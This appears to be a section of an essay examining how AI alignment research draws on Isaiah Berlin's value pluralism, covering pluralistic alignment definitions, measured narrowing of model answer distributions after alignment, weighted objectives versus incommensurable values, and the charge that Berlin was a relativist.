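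Gabriel does not cite Berlin in the text or the references, and he was right not to, because his argument is designed to avoid relying on disputed claims about the nature of value, and Berlin's thesis is such a claim. He points out that, in practice, an AI system would have to align with beliefs about value rather than with value itself. But he blurs this difference when he writes that "despite the existence of value pluralism" most people agree on certain basic protections, where "value pluralism" evidently means disagreement about values. A machine-learning researcher who first met the term there could easily assume that Berlin meant the same thing by it.

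### Three definitions of a pluralistic model

Sorensen and colleagues define three ways in which a model can be pluralistic. An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question, either as a set or in one response that combines them. The name comes from the Overton window, a term in political science for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. A steerably pluralistic model takes an additional input, such as a culture, a school of thought or a value, and gives an answer faithful to it. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If the population is Canadians and 30% of them would answer yes to a question, the model answers yes 30% of the time.

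| Berlin's claim | Overton | Steerable | Distributional |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are many genuine values | Not needed: all the answers may appeal to one value | Can draw on it, if the inputs are values | Not needed |
| Values are objective | Partly: evidence can make an answer reasonable, but so can popularity | Not needed: designers decide which inputs to allow | Not needed: only frequency counts |
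| Some values are incompatible | Shows a conflict mainly when people divide over it | Can show one, if the user steers to each value in turn | Shows only how people divide |
| Some values are incommensurable | Respected, not needed | Respected, not needed | Respected, not needed |
| Choice can bring real loss | Only if an answer mentions the loss | Not needed | Not needed |

The three definitions conflict least with incommensurability. Unlike the formula in *Value Kaleidoscope*, none of them adds values up into a single score, although some of the benchmarks that Sorensen and colleagues propose in the *Roadmap* need such a formula. But a model can leave values uncombined even if they could be combined, so a monist could build all three kinds of model.

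Objectivity is harder to assess because it depends on what counts as "reasonable". The Roadmap defines an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. It defines an answer as correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with it. Under both definitions, enough agreement qualifies an answer even without evidence. Designers may also add their own restrictions, for safety or other reasons.

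Neither Berlin nor Rawls judged a view by how many people agree with it. By reasonable disagreement, Rawls and Larmore mean disagreement among people who reason in good faith, so a view does not qualify just because millions hold it carelessly. For Berlin, other people must be able to see the point of an end. The destroyers of blue make up half the divided town, which is a significant swath, so their answer enters the Overton window unless a designer excludes it. Few people now want to live by the civic virtue that Berlin found in Machiavelli, so a count of those who agree might leave it out, although Berlin could recognise its ends without sharing them.

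Sorensen and colleagues suggest a procedure for finding the window that improves on their definition. Researchers would survey people's answers to a question, group similar ones, and then poll people again on which answers are reasonable. A respondent can call an answer reasonable without agreeing with it, so the second poll comes close to Berlin's test of recognition. The designers would still have to choose how much support is enough. They warn that a badly drawn window could produce false balance, and suggest that the model might report the support or certainty behind each answer alongside it.

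Counting supporters fails in a different way in the unanimous town, where everyone endorses the curfew. Provided that the residents come from various backgrounds, "impose the curfew" counts as the correct answer for them, and an Overton-pluralistic model has no other answer to offer. Researchers might preserve the residents' regret over their lost liberty by grouping replies by meaning, but they would drop it by recording only yes or no.

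Steerable pluralism can come closer to Berlin, because the Roadmap allows particular values among the inputs. A user could ask for an answer faithful to liberty and then for one faithful to security, and see the conflict over the curfew even though no two residents disagree. But she would have to know which values to ask about, and each answer would present one value without the other. The Roadmap also suggests that a hard moral question may have only one faithful answer within a given ethical framework, even if a population is divided over it. Berlin's examples count against the idea that a framework settles such questions. A single outlook can include both rigorous justice and mercy, and a judge who holds it faithfully still has to choose between them when she passes sentence.

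The distributional definition has the least to do with Berlin, since it covers only how often people give an answer and not their reasons. Sorensen and colleagues intend it for researchers who want to simulate a population or try out a survey before running it, and who therefore need an accurate copy of public opinion, including its prejudices. They acknowledge that such a model would voice harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and suggest limiting it to a window of reasonableness.

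The definitions in "A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment" could stay the same if the reference to Berlin were replaced by the remark that people disagree. His thesis could matter only where the paper discusses steering towards particular values, and there it lists values as one kind of input among several.

### What alignment did to the spread of answers

The paper's one experiment concerns distributional pluralism. A raw language model learns to predict text by many writers, which encourages it to reproduce the mix of what they write. The further training that turns it into a helpful assistant does not encourage this, and Sorensen and colleagues suspected that this training moves a model's answers away from those of the public.

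The Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment compares raw and aligned versions of several models, from the LLaMA, LLaMA2, Gemma and GPT-3 families, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. GlobalOpinionQA collects questions from surveys in many countries, such as whether divorce is morally acceptable, and the paper uses 741 questions that had answers from both the United States and Japan. The Machine Personality Inventory has 120 statements, such as "Make friends easily", which people rate for how accurately each describes them. For every question, the researchers recorded the probability each model gave to each answer, averaged over five prompts.

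To compare a model with a population they used the Jensen–Shannon distance. If P stands for the shares of people who chose each answer, Q for the model's probabilities, and M for the average of the two, the distance is

d(P, Q) = √( ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M) )

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution departs from another. It is zero when the model matches the population exactly and grows as they differ more.

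The average distance from American survey answers rose from 0.43 before alignment to 0.56 after it for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2, from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion version, from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma, and only from 0.40 to 0.42 for GPT-3. For comparison, a footnote in the Roadmap puts the distance between the American and Japanese publics at 0.26. Even before alignment, all four models were further from Americans than the Japanese were, and the aligned 7-billion LLaMA2 was more than twice as far.

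GPT-3 showed the opposite change on the personality test, where its distance from human answers fell from 0.60 to 0.44. Sorensen and colleagues advise caution about this result because they could not confirm that the two versions OpenAI offered were a raw model and its aligned counterpart.

Most of the change seems to come from a narrowing of the answers. The American responses had an average entropy, a measure of how evenly they were spread, of 0.99, compared with 1.20 for the smaller raw LLaMA2 and 0.61 for its aligned version. A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment tests how much the spread alone explains by randomly shuffling each model's probabilities among the answers, which keeps the entropy the same but destroys any match between particular answers and their popularity. Even after shuffling, the raw model was closer to the Americans than the unshuffled aligned model was, at a distance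 of 0.51 compared with 0.56.

Putting the answers back in order improved the raw model's score by 0.08 and the aligned model's by 0.10. On this rough comparison, the aligned model was no worse than the raw model at picking out the popular answers, but it put too much probability on them. The exception, GPT-3 on the personality test, fits this explanation because it was the only case in which entropy rose with alignment, from 0.82 to 0.90. The evidence is limited to models available by early 2024, and Sorensen and colleagues call for much larger tests.

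The result matters to anyone who worries about whose opinions a chatbot expresses. That concern is political in Tocqueville's sense more than in Berlin's, and the result would have been the same whether or not Berlin was right about values. Making friends easily is a trait, and disagreement about who has it involves no conflict of values. The question about divorce does involve values, but a survey records one choice per person, so a man who ticks "acceptable" while torn between freedom and commitment is recorded the same way as a man who was never in doubt. In the unanimous town, where every resident would tick the box for the curfew, a model that put nearly all its probability on one answer would match the population better than a model that spread its probability across several.

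## Incommensurable values and weighted objectives

An optimising system searches for the option with the highest score. If several things matter, its designers must first combine them into one number, but Berlin's fourth claim is that some values have no common measure. The claim therefore bears on much AI research. Most of the alignment papers sampled for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) adopt utility maximisation, in which a system tries to maximise a numerical function that represents what a person values. Researchers have noted the conflict with incommensurability several times but have seldom connected it with Berlin.

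### Benchmarks that keep the scores apart

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models, and most benchmarks produce one score. In the *Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen and colleagues call single-score benchmarks monistic and define three pluralistic alternatives.

A multi-objective benchmark measures a model on several objectives and reports every result. The objectives might be scores on test sets, ratings from a reward model, or obedience to a rule such as one against giving financial advice. One model is a Pareto improvement on another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The top of the leaderboard is the Pareto frontier, the set of models that have no Pareto improvement among the other models. Because the frontier can be large, a user may want to rank its members with a commensurating function, a formula that combines scores on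 several objectives into one number. Sorensen and colleagues ask only that people who combine scores do so openly and report the separate scores, so that others can propose a different formula. They point out that developers already trade a chatbot's helpfulness against its harmlessness, often without saying so, through the mix of training data or the vague preferences of raters.

A trade-off steerable benchmark tests whether one model can follow different commensurating functions on request. Suppose an AI adviser must recommend one of two policies to the town considering a curfew, and each policy has invented scores out of 10 for liberty and security. Option A keeps the streets open and pays for more patrols, and it scores 8 for liberty and 3 for security. Option B, the night curfew, scores 4 and 7. One user tells the adviser to give liberty a weight of 0.4 and security 0.6, so A totals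 5.0 and B totals 5.8. Another user reverses the weights, so A totals 6.0 and B totals 5.2. Sorensen and colleagues suggest adding up how well a model does on each formula when a user steers it to that formula. An adviser that recommends B to the first user and A to the second scores 5.8 + 6.0 = 11.8, while one that gives both users the same advice scores 11.0, whichever option it recommends.

A jury-pluralistic benchmark starts from people instead of objectives. Each juror has a function that scores any answer, and a welfare function combines the jurors' scores. Sorensen and colleagues offer a family of welfare functions with an adjustable setting, α:

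W = ( (1/n) Σ jᵢ^(1−α) )^(1/(1−α))

Here jᵢ is the score from juror *i* and *n* is the number of jurors. At α = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so the geometric mean replaces it. Suppose two jurors give one answer scores of 9 and 1, and both give another answer a 4. At α = 0 the formula is a plain average, and the first answer wins 5 to 4. At α = 1 the first answer loses 3 to 4. As α grows without limit, only the least satisfied juror's score counts, and the first answer loses 1 to 4.

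This benchmark needs a common scale across people. Each juror gives one number, so she does any weighing of liberty against security before the benchmark is applied. If every resident of the unanimous town scored the curfew at 7, the formula would return 7 for every value of α, and the result would not reflect their regret.

Citing an encyclopedia entry by Hsieh and Andersson, Sorensen and colleagues write that many value pluralists think values are incommensurable and "cannot be traded off". They concede that trade-off steerable benchmarks "(and most of machine learning)" do not fit this view, and add that the jury approach also assumes commensurability.

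The concession goes further than Berlin's thesis requires. Berlin thought that people trade values off, and denied only that there is a fixed rate for doing so. He would not object to a user who looks at A and B, decides that security matters more in this town this winter, and sets the weight on liberty to 0.4, because the number only records her judgment. He would object if she kept the weight at 0.4 and used it to decide next year's questions about street cameras and protest marches.

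### What the scores leave open

If liberty has weight *w* and security has weight 1 − *w*, option A scores 8*w* + 3(1 − *w*), or 3 + 5*w*, and option B scores 4*w* + 7(1 − *w*), or 7 − 3*w*. A scores higher only if *w* is greater than 0.5, and the four original scores don't determine whether it is.

Setting both weights to 0.5 is not neutral between the two values, because the result depends on the units. If the council scores security out of 20 instead of 10, A has 6, B has 14, and A needs a weight on liberty of more than two-thirds to win. A weight is an exchange rate between points of liberty and points of security, so equal weights treat one point of each as equivalent, whatever scales the council chose.

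Other formulas are possible, and they disagree too.

| Rule for combining the scores | A | B | Winner | Winner if security is out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty 0.4, security 0.6 | 5.0 | 5.8 | B | B |
| Liberty 0.6, security 0.4 | 6.0 | 5.2 | A | B |
| Multiply the scores | 24 | 28 | B | B |
| Take the lower score | 3 | 4 | B | A |
| Liberty first, security only to break ties | 8 | 4 | A | A |

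Multiplying the scores avoids the problem of units but still fixes an exchange rate, since doubling security exactly makes up for halving liberty. The last rule, a lexical ordering, compares options on security only if they tie on liberty, just as a dictionary compares second letters only if the first letters match. It ranks every pair of options without an exchange rate, but it lets the smallest gain in liberty outweigh any amount of security.

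We can still rule out some options without a formula. A curfew that the police never enforced might score 4 for liberty and 3 for security, and A and B are both Pareto improvements on it. But a Pareto comparison does not rank A against B.

Weighted sums can also rule out compromise, which Berlin recommended. Suppose the council could close only the town centre at night, which scores 5.5 on liberty and 5 on security. This is safer than A and freer than B, so it belongs on the frontier. But with equal weights it scores 5.25, against 5.5 for each of the others. Raising the weight on liberty widens A's lead over it, and lowering that weight widens B's. A system that maximises a weighted sum will therefore never recommend this compromise, whatever the weights. A system that ranked each option by its lower score would recommend it.

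### The Specification Trap

Austin Spizzirri of Belmont University makes the fullest argument from Berlin to a conclusion about AI. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri 2026), which first appeared in December 2025 and was revised the following April, argues against what he calls static alignment, fixing a representation of human values and optimising towards it. The paper combines three philosophical claims. The first is David Hume's point that facts alone cannot establish what ought to happen, so records of human choices cannot settle what is right. The second is Berlin's value pluralism. The third, which Spizzirri calls the extended frame problem, is that an AI system will change the world in ways that make its fixed values out of date. For example, a system trained to be transparent by explaining itself clearly may later produce clear explanations that do not reflect how it reached its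 answers.

The part that relies on Berlin has four steps:

1. Fundamental values such as liberty, equality, justice, mercy, loyalty and honesty are often incommensurable, with no common measure that would rank them on one scale.
2. Therefore no total ordering of states of the world by their value exists. (In a total ordering, one of any two states is better or they are exactly equal.)
3. A utility function gives every state a number, and so always produces a total ordering.
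4. Therefore no consistent utility function can represent human values completely.

The first step reports Berlin accurately. Spizzirri writes "often", which respects Berlin's remark that not all human goals are commensurable, and he rightly presents the claim as one about values themselves and not about human ignorance. He cites *Four Essays on Liberty* without a page number. The third step is a matter of mathematics and is correct. (Its converse is false. If liberty can take any value on a continuous scale, the liberty-first ranking is a total ordering with no utility function, because each level of liberty would need a stretch of the number line to itself, and there are too many levels for that.)

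The weak point is the move from the first step, which is about values, to the second, which is about states of the world. The liberty-first rule shows that someone can rank every option without a common unit. Berlin would not accept that rule either, but his thesis is compatible with a complete ranking even without it. A councillor might have no formula or fixed priorities, yet judge each proposal on its merits, always reach a verdict, and never contradict herself. Listing the proposals in her order of preference and numbering them from the bottom gives a utility function. It could not have predicted her verdicts, since it only records them. Her ranking is complete, although liberty and security remain incommensurable for her in Berlin's sense.

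Berlin's thesis rules out a general formula that would produce a person's ranking of options from amounts of liberty and security. Crowder observes that a monist can admit that values conflict and still claim that one correct formula resolves every conflict. Someone who chooses weights for liberty and security and treats them as correct for every case is a monist of this kind.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that using utility functions to represent people's overall value judgments assumes both that values are always commensurable and that the resulting preferences are always complete. It treats these as separate assumptions, citing the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson against the first and Ruth Chang against the second. It does not cite Berlin against either.

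### Rankings with gaps

Spizzirri's second step needs a separate argument, such as the small-improvement argument. The case of the violinist, who stayed torn between the orchestra and the teaching post when the orchestra offered another £500, illustrates it. If a utility function described her preferences, it would have to give the two original offers the same number, since she thinks neither is better. It would give the improved orchestra offer a higher number than the original one, and therefore a higher number than the teaching post. But she does not think the improved offer is better than the teaching post, so this one case is enough to make her ranking incomplete, and no utility function describes her preferences.

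On Chang's view, the violinist has compared the offers and found them "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Options can therefore be comparable even when the values behind them are incommensurable. Whether the offers are on a par or incomparable makes no difference to utility functions, because a number can only be larger than, smaller than or equal to another. So parity would support Spizzirri's second step as well as incomparability would.

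Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have utility functions, and proposes two replacements. The first, a partial ordering, represents gaps of this kind by allowing two options to be incommensurate, as well as better, worse or equal. The second, an uncertain ordering, gives the probability that one option is better, say 70% for A and 30% for B. It suits the sceptic who thinks that the violinist merely cannot tell which offer is better, since it is compatible with a correct ranking that nobody has yet discovered. Spizzirri, who holds that there is no right weighting to discover, rejects this interpretation of Berlin.

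The two replacements lead to different behaviour. If the violinist thinks each offer is equally likely to be better, the extra £500 makes the orchestra a slightly better bet, and she should take it. Under a partial ordering, the extra £500 doesn't determine which offer she should take.

Eckersley does not cite Berlin and reaches incomplete rankings by another route. Philosophers who study population ethics have proved that several attractive principles about the number and welfare of people cannot all be true. In the simplest kind of case, three principles require that X is better than Y, Y better than Z, and Z better than X. Leaving one of these comparisons open does not help, because if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X must be better than Z. Eckersley proves that at least two comparisons in any such cycle have to stay open. If the ranking is instead probabilistic, at least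 one principle in a cycle of *n* steps has a chance of at least 1/*n* of being violated, which is a third in this case. All these principles are about welfare, so the problem arises even for someone who thinks that welfare is the only value, and a gap in a ranking therefore does not prove Berlin's pluralism.

A ranking can be analysed mathematically even if it leaves some pairs of options uncompared. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory that drops the assumption that people can compare any two alternatives. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, showed how to represent an incomplete ranking by a set of utility functions instead of one. Their theorem covers lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities, and requires the ranking to satisfy the other standard axioms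 of expected utility theory. One lottery then ranks at least as high as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. They also proved a uniqueness result for the set.

In the curfew example, suppose the set contains every weighted sum in which the weight on liberty lies between 0.4 and 0.7. Some of these rank A above B and others rank B above A, so the two are unranked. Suppose the police then suggest closing the streets for only one hour after the bars shut, which scores 7 for liberty and 6 for security. This gives up one point of liberty for three of security compared with A, so it scores higher than A at every weight on liberty below 0.75. It also scores higher than B at every weight above 0.25, because it gives up one point of security for three of liberty. The one-hour closure therefore ranks above both, and the town has a clearly best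 policy even though A and B remain unranked.

A Pareto comparison could not have reached this verdict, because the one-hour closure has less liberty than A and less security than B. Pareto comparison allows every weight from 0 to 1, including weights that no sensible person would use. It could not rank two policies even if one saved hundreds of lives and the other only spared people a few minutes' inconvenience. A pluralist can exclude those weights and rank the two policies.

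The theorem counts against the broadest version of Spizzirri's conclusion. In his abstract he sums up Berlin's pluralism as the claim that human values "resist consistent formalization", and in his introduction he concludes that no consistent formal object can represent them completely. But a set of utility functions is a consistent formal object that can represent an incomplete ranking. Later in the paper he is more careful, directing the argument at utility functions and granting that a Pareto frontier can represent several incommensurable objectives without forcing them onto one scale.

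However, Dubra and colleagues' theorem doesn't show that Berlin's values fit such a set of functions. Using weights from 0.4 to 0.7 is itself a general rule, which mechanically decides every case where the functions agree.

### Reasonable choice in particular cases

Berlin addressed this problem late in life in *Pluralism and Liberalism* (1994), a short article with the philosopher Bernard Williams. Crowder had argued that if values are incommensurable, reason cannot determine a choice between them, and that pluralism therefore gives liberalism no support. Berlin and Williams replied that he had confused two claims.

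Berlin and Williams distinguished two senses in which values can lack a common measure. In the narrow sense, values have no common currency, such as the utilitarian's happiness. In the wider sense, there is also no other definite and general procedure for resolving conflicts between them, such as a rule that one value always comes first. Berlin and Williams accepted pluralism in the wider sense, which rules out the liberty-first ordering as well as the weighted sum.

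Berlin and Williams thought it obviously true that reason does not require any single value to win in every case, but obviously false that reason can never help decide which value should win in a particular case. Justice should often prevail over loyalty, but in some circumstances loyalty matters more, and reasonable people can discuss which circumstances these are and perhaps agree. Crowder had suggested that such judgments come down to personal preference. Berlin and Williams asked why judging that loyalty matters more in a particular case should be any less rational than adopting a rule that justice always wins. They added that people who disagree about cases are at least as likely to disagree about the rule.

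The reply leaves open whether rankings are complete. Berlin and Williams hold that reason can guide choices between values in some cases, but it may offer no guidance in others. Their position therefore allows for both the councillor who always reaches a verdict and the violinist who cannot. Spizzirri's second step would follow from the radical reading of Berlin, on which values cannot be compared at all, but the 1994 article is strong evidence that Berlin did not accept that reading, at least by then. Spizzirri's conclusion about utility functions requires both Berlin's thesis and the claim that some options are incomparable or on a par.

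Spizzirri also argues that even if designers keep a Pareto frontier and refuse to choose a formula, the system must eventually pick one option. He sees three ways it can do that. It can use a hidden weighting, which brings back the common measure. It can break ties arbitrarily, which gives up the claim to follow human values. Or it can ask a person every time, which is impractical on a large scale and, he argues, brings back Hume's problem with each decision. Eckersley adds other responses to asking for supervision or choosing at random. A system could do nothing, treat the options as equally good, look harder for a clearly better option, or do research that might break the tie. The one-hour closure shows why looking harder can be worthwhile.

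Berlin and Williams suggest another possibility, that the system might judge the particular case. Spizzirri would probably call this a hidden weighting, and we can describe any choice of A over B by saying that *w* was above 0.5. But suppose the council keeps the streets open in a quiet year and imposes a curfew after a run of attacks, although each option's scores are the same both times. No constant weight fits both decisions, yet the council has not contradicted itself, because the circumstances were different. A choice in one case does not commit anyone to the same weight in the next.

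For the same reason, Spizzirri is wrong to suggest that rankings which shift with context must violate transitivity, the requirement that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z. Someone can put honesty before kindness with a friend who is about to publish a bad novel, and kindness before honesty with a friend who is dying, without violating transitivity, because the options in the two cases are different.

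Spizzirri ends up close to Berlin and Williams. He recommends "open" systems that would resolve conflicts case by case and revise their resolutions, which he calls a way of living with pluralism and "all that humans manage". But he thinks only a system whose goals and concepts keep developing through contact with people could do this for values in general, and Berlin's thesis does not imply that. A program that never changed could still weigh values differently in different situations, as the formula in *Value Kaleidoscope* does when its relevance scores change with the action. If fixed systems become more dangerous as they grow more capable, as Spizzirri argues, the reasons come from his other two claims and from evidence about how AI agents behave.

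His examples also mix incommensurability with other problems. In one, a content moderation system must balance freedom of expression, user safety, cultural sensitivity and factual accuracy, and no set of weights resolves every conflict without sacrificing something that matters. This example illustrates incompatibility and loss, Berlin's third and fifth claims. The saver who wanted both high interest and easy access to her money also had to sacrifice something, although she could measure both in pounds.

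Spizzirri objects that developers who train models on human ratings combine the preferences of people with incompatible values by majority vote or averaging. This problem comes from disagreement between people, and it would remain even if each person's own values were commensurable. Incommensurability arises earlier, when a single rater has to choose between two answers.

An invented case shows how training handles such choices. Raters compare a frank reply to a bad poem with a gentle one, and split evenly. After a typing error in the frank reply is corrected, raters still split evenly between it and the gentle one, although nine in ten prefer the corrected frank reply to the uncorrected one. A standard reward model turns the difference between two replies' scores into the probability that a rater prefers one to the other. Even splits therefore require equal scores, and the nine-in-ten preference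 requires a large gap, so no three scores can fit the data. With equal numbers of each comparison, training settles on scores that predict the corrected frank reply will beat the gentle one 64% of the time rather than 50%, and its uncorrected version 76% of the time rather than 90%.

The same data could come from raters who were torn between honesty and kindness, or from two equal groups, one firmly in favour of each. Eckersley similarly notes that when a person says she cannot decide between two actions, existing systems interpret this as meaning either that she does not know which is better or that the two are nearly equal. He thinks she may sometimes be torn between objectives that nobody can trade off against each other. A survey that offered "torn" as a separate answer would distinguish torn raters from two firmly opposed groups, which the usual choice between two replies cannot do.

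*The Specification Trap* states Berlin's claim about incommensurability correctly, and its argument against utility functions depends on that claim, not just on the fact that people disagree. It is therefore rated "accurate" for attribution and "used" for use. These ratings do not cover the further step from incommensurable values to incomplete rankings, or the summary of Berlin as having shown that values resist formalisation.

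The 1994 article contains a stronger statement about machines than anything Spizzirri cites. Berlin and Williams wrote that some conflicts, especially in public policy, are better settled by simple rules that everyone can read, and others by judgment, but that no mechanical procedure can tell which are which. They concluded that "practical decision could not in principle be made completely algorithmic". This fits Spizzirri's reply to people who hope to program a system with preferences about how to settle conflicts, which is that those preferences can also conflict.

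The statement's implications for a neural network are less clear. Berlin and Williams were arguing against priority rules that a person could write down. A trained network is an algorithm in the mathematical sense, but it follows no such rule. A network that copied the councillor's verdicts would not refute Berlin and Williams, because it would have learned from someone who decided without an algorithm.

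### Hard choices without Berlin

*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) reaches a similar view of AI design without citing Berlin. It takes its main ideas from Chang. It quotes her description of hard choices, in which the alternatives are "in the same neighborhood of value" but very different in kind, so neither is better even though the choice may matter a great deal.

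Dobbe and colleagues treat the difficulty of specifying values as a form of vagueness, which they illustrate with the ancient puzzle of how many grains of sand make a heap. They connect three answers to the puzzle with three attitudes to AI. Some philosophers believe that there is an exact number, although nobody knows it. Dobbe and colleagues associate this view with the attempt to make machines learn people's preferences, which assumes that a complete set of preferences exists to be found. Other philosophers hold that the boundary depends on how a community uses the word, and Dobbe and colleagues connect this view with research on fairness and its many competing definitions. The third answer, which they call ontic incomparabilism, is that the world contains no fact about where the boundary lies. They identify this view with value pluralism and describe values as "indeterminately varied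 and incommensurable", so that no ethical scheme could cover everything that all people will ever care about.

Berlin's claim is different. He thought that human ends were many but limited in number, and that we can tell them apart. A community could end an argument about heaps by agreeing that a heap has at least a thousand grains. But even if the town agreed on exact definitions of liberty and security, choosing between them would be just as hard. Dobbe and colleagues do state clearly that value pluralism is more than the sociological fact that people hold different beliefs about values, a distinction that several AI papers miss.

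Their proposal moves away from that distinction. Chang wrote about one person or authority weighing options, and Dobbe and colleagues acknowledge that they are adapting her ideas to groups of people with different interests and unequal power. They describe difficult decisions at each stage of building a system, such as whom to include, what to leave out of the model, how to test it, and whether people can refuse to use it or complain effectively. For example, a team might have to choose between a deep-learning model that performs better and a simpler one that the team can explain to the people affected. Dobbe and colleagues want developers to set up channels for those people to object, and to keep open the option of not building the system.

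They define hard choices in AI development as situations that require deliberation "in order to make the options technically commensurable". On this account, people create the common measure by deciding on a weight, which is more realistic than supposing that an engineer can find it in the data. Berlin could agree that the town has to decide. He would add that agreeing on *w* = 0.4 makes a calculation possible without making a point of security worth any particular amount of liberty, so the residents would still have lost something even if the weighted total showed no loss.

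The main safeguard that Dobbe and colleagues recommend is dissent, which any town whose residents disagreed would need, whether or not their values were incommensurable. In the unanimous town, a channel for objections to the curfew would receive none. Dobbe and colleagues' definition of a hard choice still applies there, since patrols and a curfew may be on a par for every resident, but the developers would have to find that out by asking people what they were giving up.

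## Objective values and the charge of relativism

Berlin held that values are objective. A person can accept that liberty and security have no common measure without sharing this belief, and regard both as preferences, like a taste for coffee. A one-sentence summary of Berlin's view easily loses the claim that values are objective, because "there is no single right answer" sounds like "there are no wrong answers". He thought that many moral questions have no single right answer, but he denied that every answer is as good as any other. Some readers who knew his work well doubted that he could justify holding both views.

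### The charge against Berlin

Leo Strauss, a political philosopher at the University of Chicago, accused Berlin of relativism in 1961. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin asks for a frontier around each person that no government may cross. He also denies that any value, including liberty, outranks the others always and everywhere. Strauss thought Berlin could not have both, since an inviolable frontier needs a foundation that does not depend on time or place.

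Berlin's wording made the charge harder to answer. He wrote in the lecture of "an absolute right to refuse to behave inhumanly", but on its last page he approvingly quoted the economist Joseph Schumpeter's remark that civilised people know their convictions are only relatively valid and stand by them anyway. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Isaiah Berlin*, he used "absolute" in several senses. Sometimes he meant that a value is worth having for its own sake, sometimes that it holds for human beings whatever their circumstances, and sometimes that nothing may override it. Only the last sense is hard to reconcile with the compromises he recommended.

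Arnaldo Momigliano, a historian of the ancient world and a friend of Berlin's, reached a similar conclusion in 1976 from Berlin's work on Giambattista Vico and Johann Gottfried Herder. On Berlin's account, these eighteenth-century thinkers held that every culture has its own character, which runs through everything its members do. Berlin once explained the idea by saying that the way the Portuguese eat, dance and make laws has more in common with the way they speak than with the way the Germans do these things. If so, Portuguese justice and German justice belong to different wholes, and it is hard to see what standard anyone could fairly apply to both.

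Berlin replied in *Alleged Relativism in Eighteenth-Century European Thought* (1980). In a passage that seems to come from this essay, reproduced online as *Isaiah Berlin on the difference between pluralism and relativism*, he noted that Vico condemned the injustice of Homeric society in absolute terms and that Herder denounced Alexander, Caesar and Charlemagne for destroying local cultures. He argued that a consistent relativist could have done neither, whereas pluralism "merely denies that there is one, and only one, true morality". In *The Pursuit of the Ideal* he added that all human beings share a basic sense of good and evil, which would explain why people from very different societies can all condemn slavery, ritual murder and the Nazi gas chambers.

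In *Isaiah Berlin on pluralism*, an extract from the last essay he wrote, Berlin (1998) writes, "I am not a relativist". He describes a relativist as someone who treats kindness and concentration camps as two tastes, like coffee with milk and coffee without. He also repeats that human values are finite in number, this time guessing "74, or perhaps 122, or 26", and that anyone with enough imagination can understand why another person pursues one of them.

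The comparison with coffee has a weakness. Someone who takes milk understands that other people like their coffee black, so understanding other people cannot be what separates values from tastes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests two ways to defend the argument. Berlin may have been attacking an extreme relativist, who thinks that other people's values are impossible to imagine. Or he may have meant that understanding a value involves feeling some of its appeal. A father who would never put painting before his family, as Gauguin did, can still feel that art has a claim on him, but he need not feel that way about a stranger's taste for black coffee. The second suggestion makes better sense of Berlin's examples, although he never stated it.

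John Gray and George Crowder have mostly argued about whether Berlin's view supports liberalism. Gray accepts pluralism and thinks it refutes the claim that liberalism is right for every society. Crowder first denied that pluralism supports liberalism, then argued that liberalism follows from it, and now holds that it follows only under modern conditions. Neither reads Berlin as saying that values are matters of taste. But their dispute shows that accepting objective values settles little, since two people can agree on a complete list of genuine values and still disagree about whether every society should rank liberty highly.

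### What "objective" can mean

Berlin never defined the word, and his texts support some senses of it much better than others.

| What "objective" might mean | Berlin's view |
|---|---|
| Values exist apart from human beings | He denied this in his 1982 letter to Parekh |
| Human nature limits what people can value | He asserted this in 1998 |
| People can see the point of a value that they do not hold | He asserted this in 1988 and 1998 |
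| A value matters even for people who do not recognise it | He seems to have thought this of liberty, which only a minority has ever put first |
| Whatever people pursue as a value is acceptable | He denied this: he could understand Nazi values and thought that others had to fight them |
| One ranking of values is correct | He denied this throughout his work |

In the 1998 extract, Berlin calls values "an objective given", part of what it is to be human, but he also says that the early Romantics probably created some of them, including sincerity and the idea that a society with many opinions is better than a society with one. Before the Romantics, in his account, Catholics gave Protestants no credit for honestly believing an error, just as we give none to a man who honestly believes that twice two is seventeen. It is hard to see how a value can be a given of human nature and also be only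 two or three centuries old.

An analogy with speech offers a possible answer. The human mouth and throat can make a limited range of sounds, no language uses all of them, and a language can take up one it lacked before. Values may be similar, with human nature setting the range and history determining which of them people pursue at a given time. Berlin could then say that people make values but cannot make just anything into a value. This is a reconstruction, however, and it has a problem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes. If people's pursuit of something is enough to make it an objective value, any cruelty that people pursue qualifies. The entry would address this by considering how widely people could share the value and whether it serves some defensible idea of human welfare.

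Berlin's position is therefore easy to misreport, because the claim that there is no one correct set of values is ambiguous. It may mean that several sets are worth living by, which Berlin would accept, or that no set can be mistaken, which is relativism. If one council imposes a night curfew and another, in the same circumstances, refuses, Berlin's view allows that both chose well. The destroyers of blue have not chosen well, because nobody can see the point of what they want. A town that kept slaves would be wrong even though everyone can see what the owners gain, because slavery violates the moral core that Berlin thought human beings share.

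### No one correct set of values

At least one survey of alignment research defines pluralism as holding that values are culturally relative. Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, are more careful, though a quick reader might miss it. They write that pluralistic alignment rests on the premise that "there isn't one 'correct' set of human values" for AI systems to adopt, but they do not attribute this premise to Berlin. Two paragraphs later, they report his view that fundamental values "sometimes cannot be reconciled theoretically" and that their incompatibility "does not make them less valid". In the next sentence, they distinguish value pluralism from relativism, which they define as the view that all values are equally valid, and from absolutism, the view that only one set is true.

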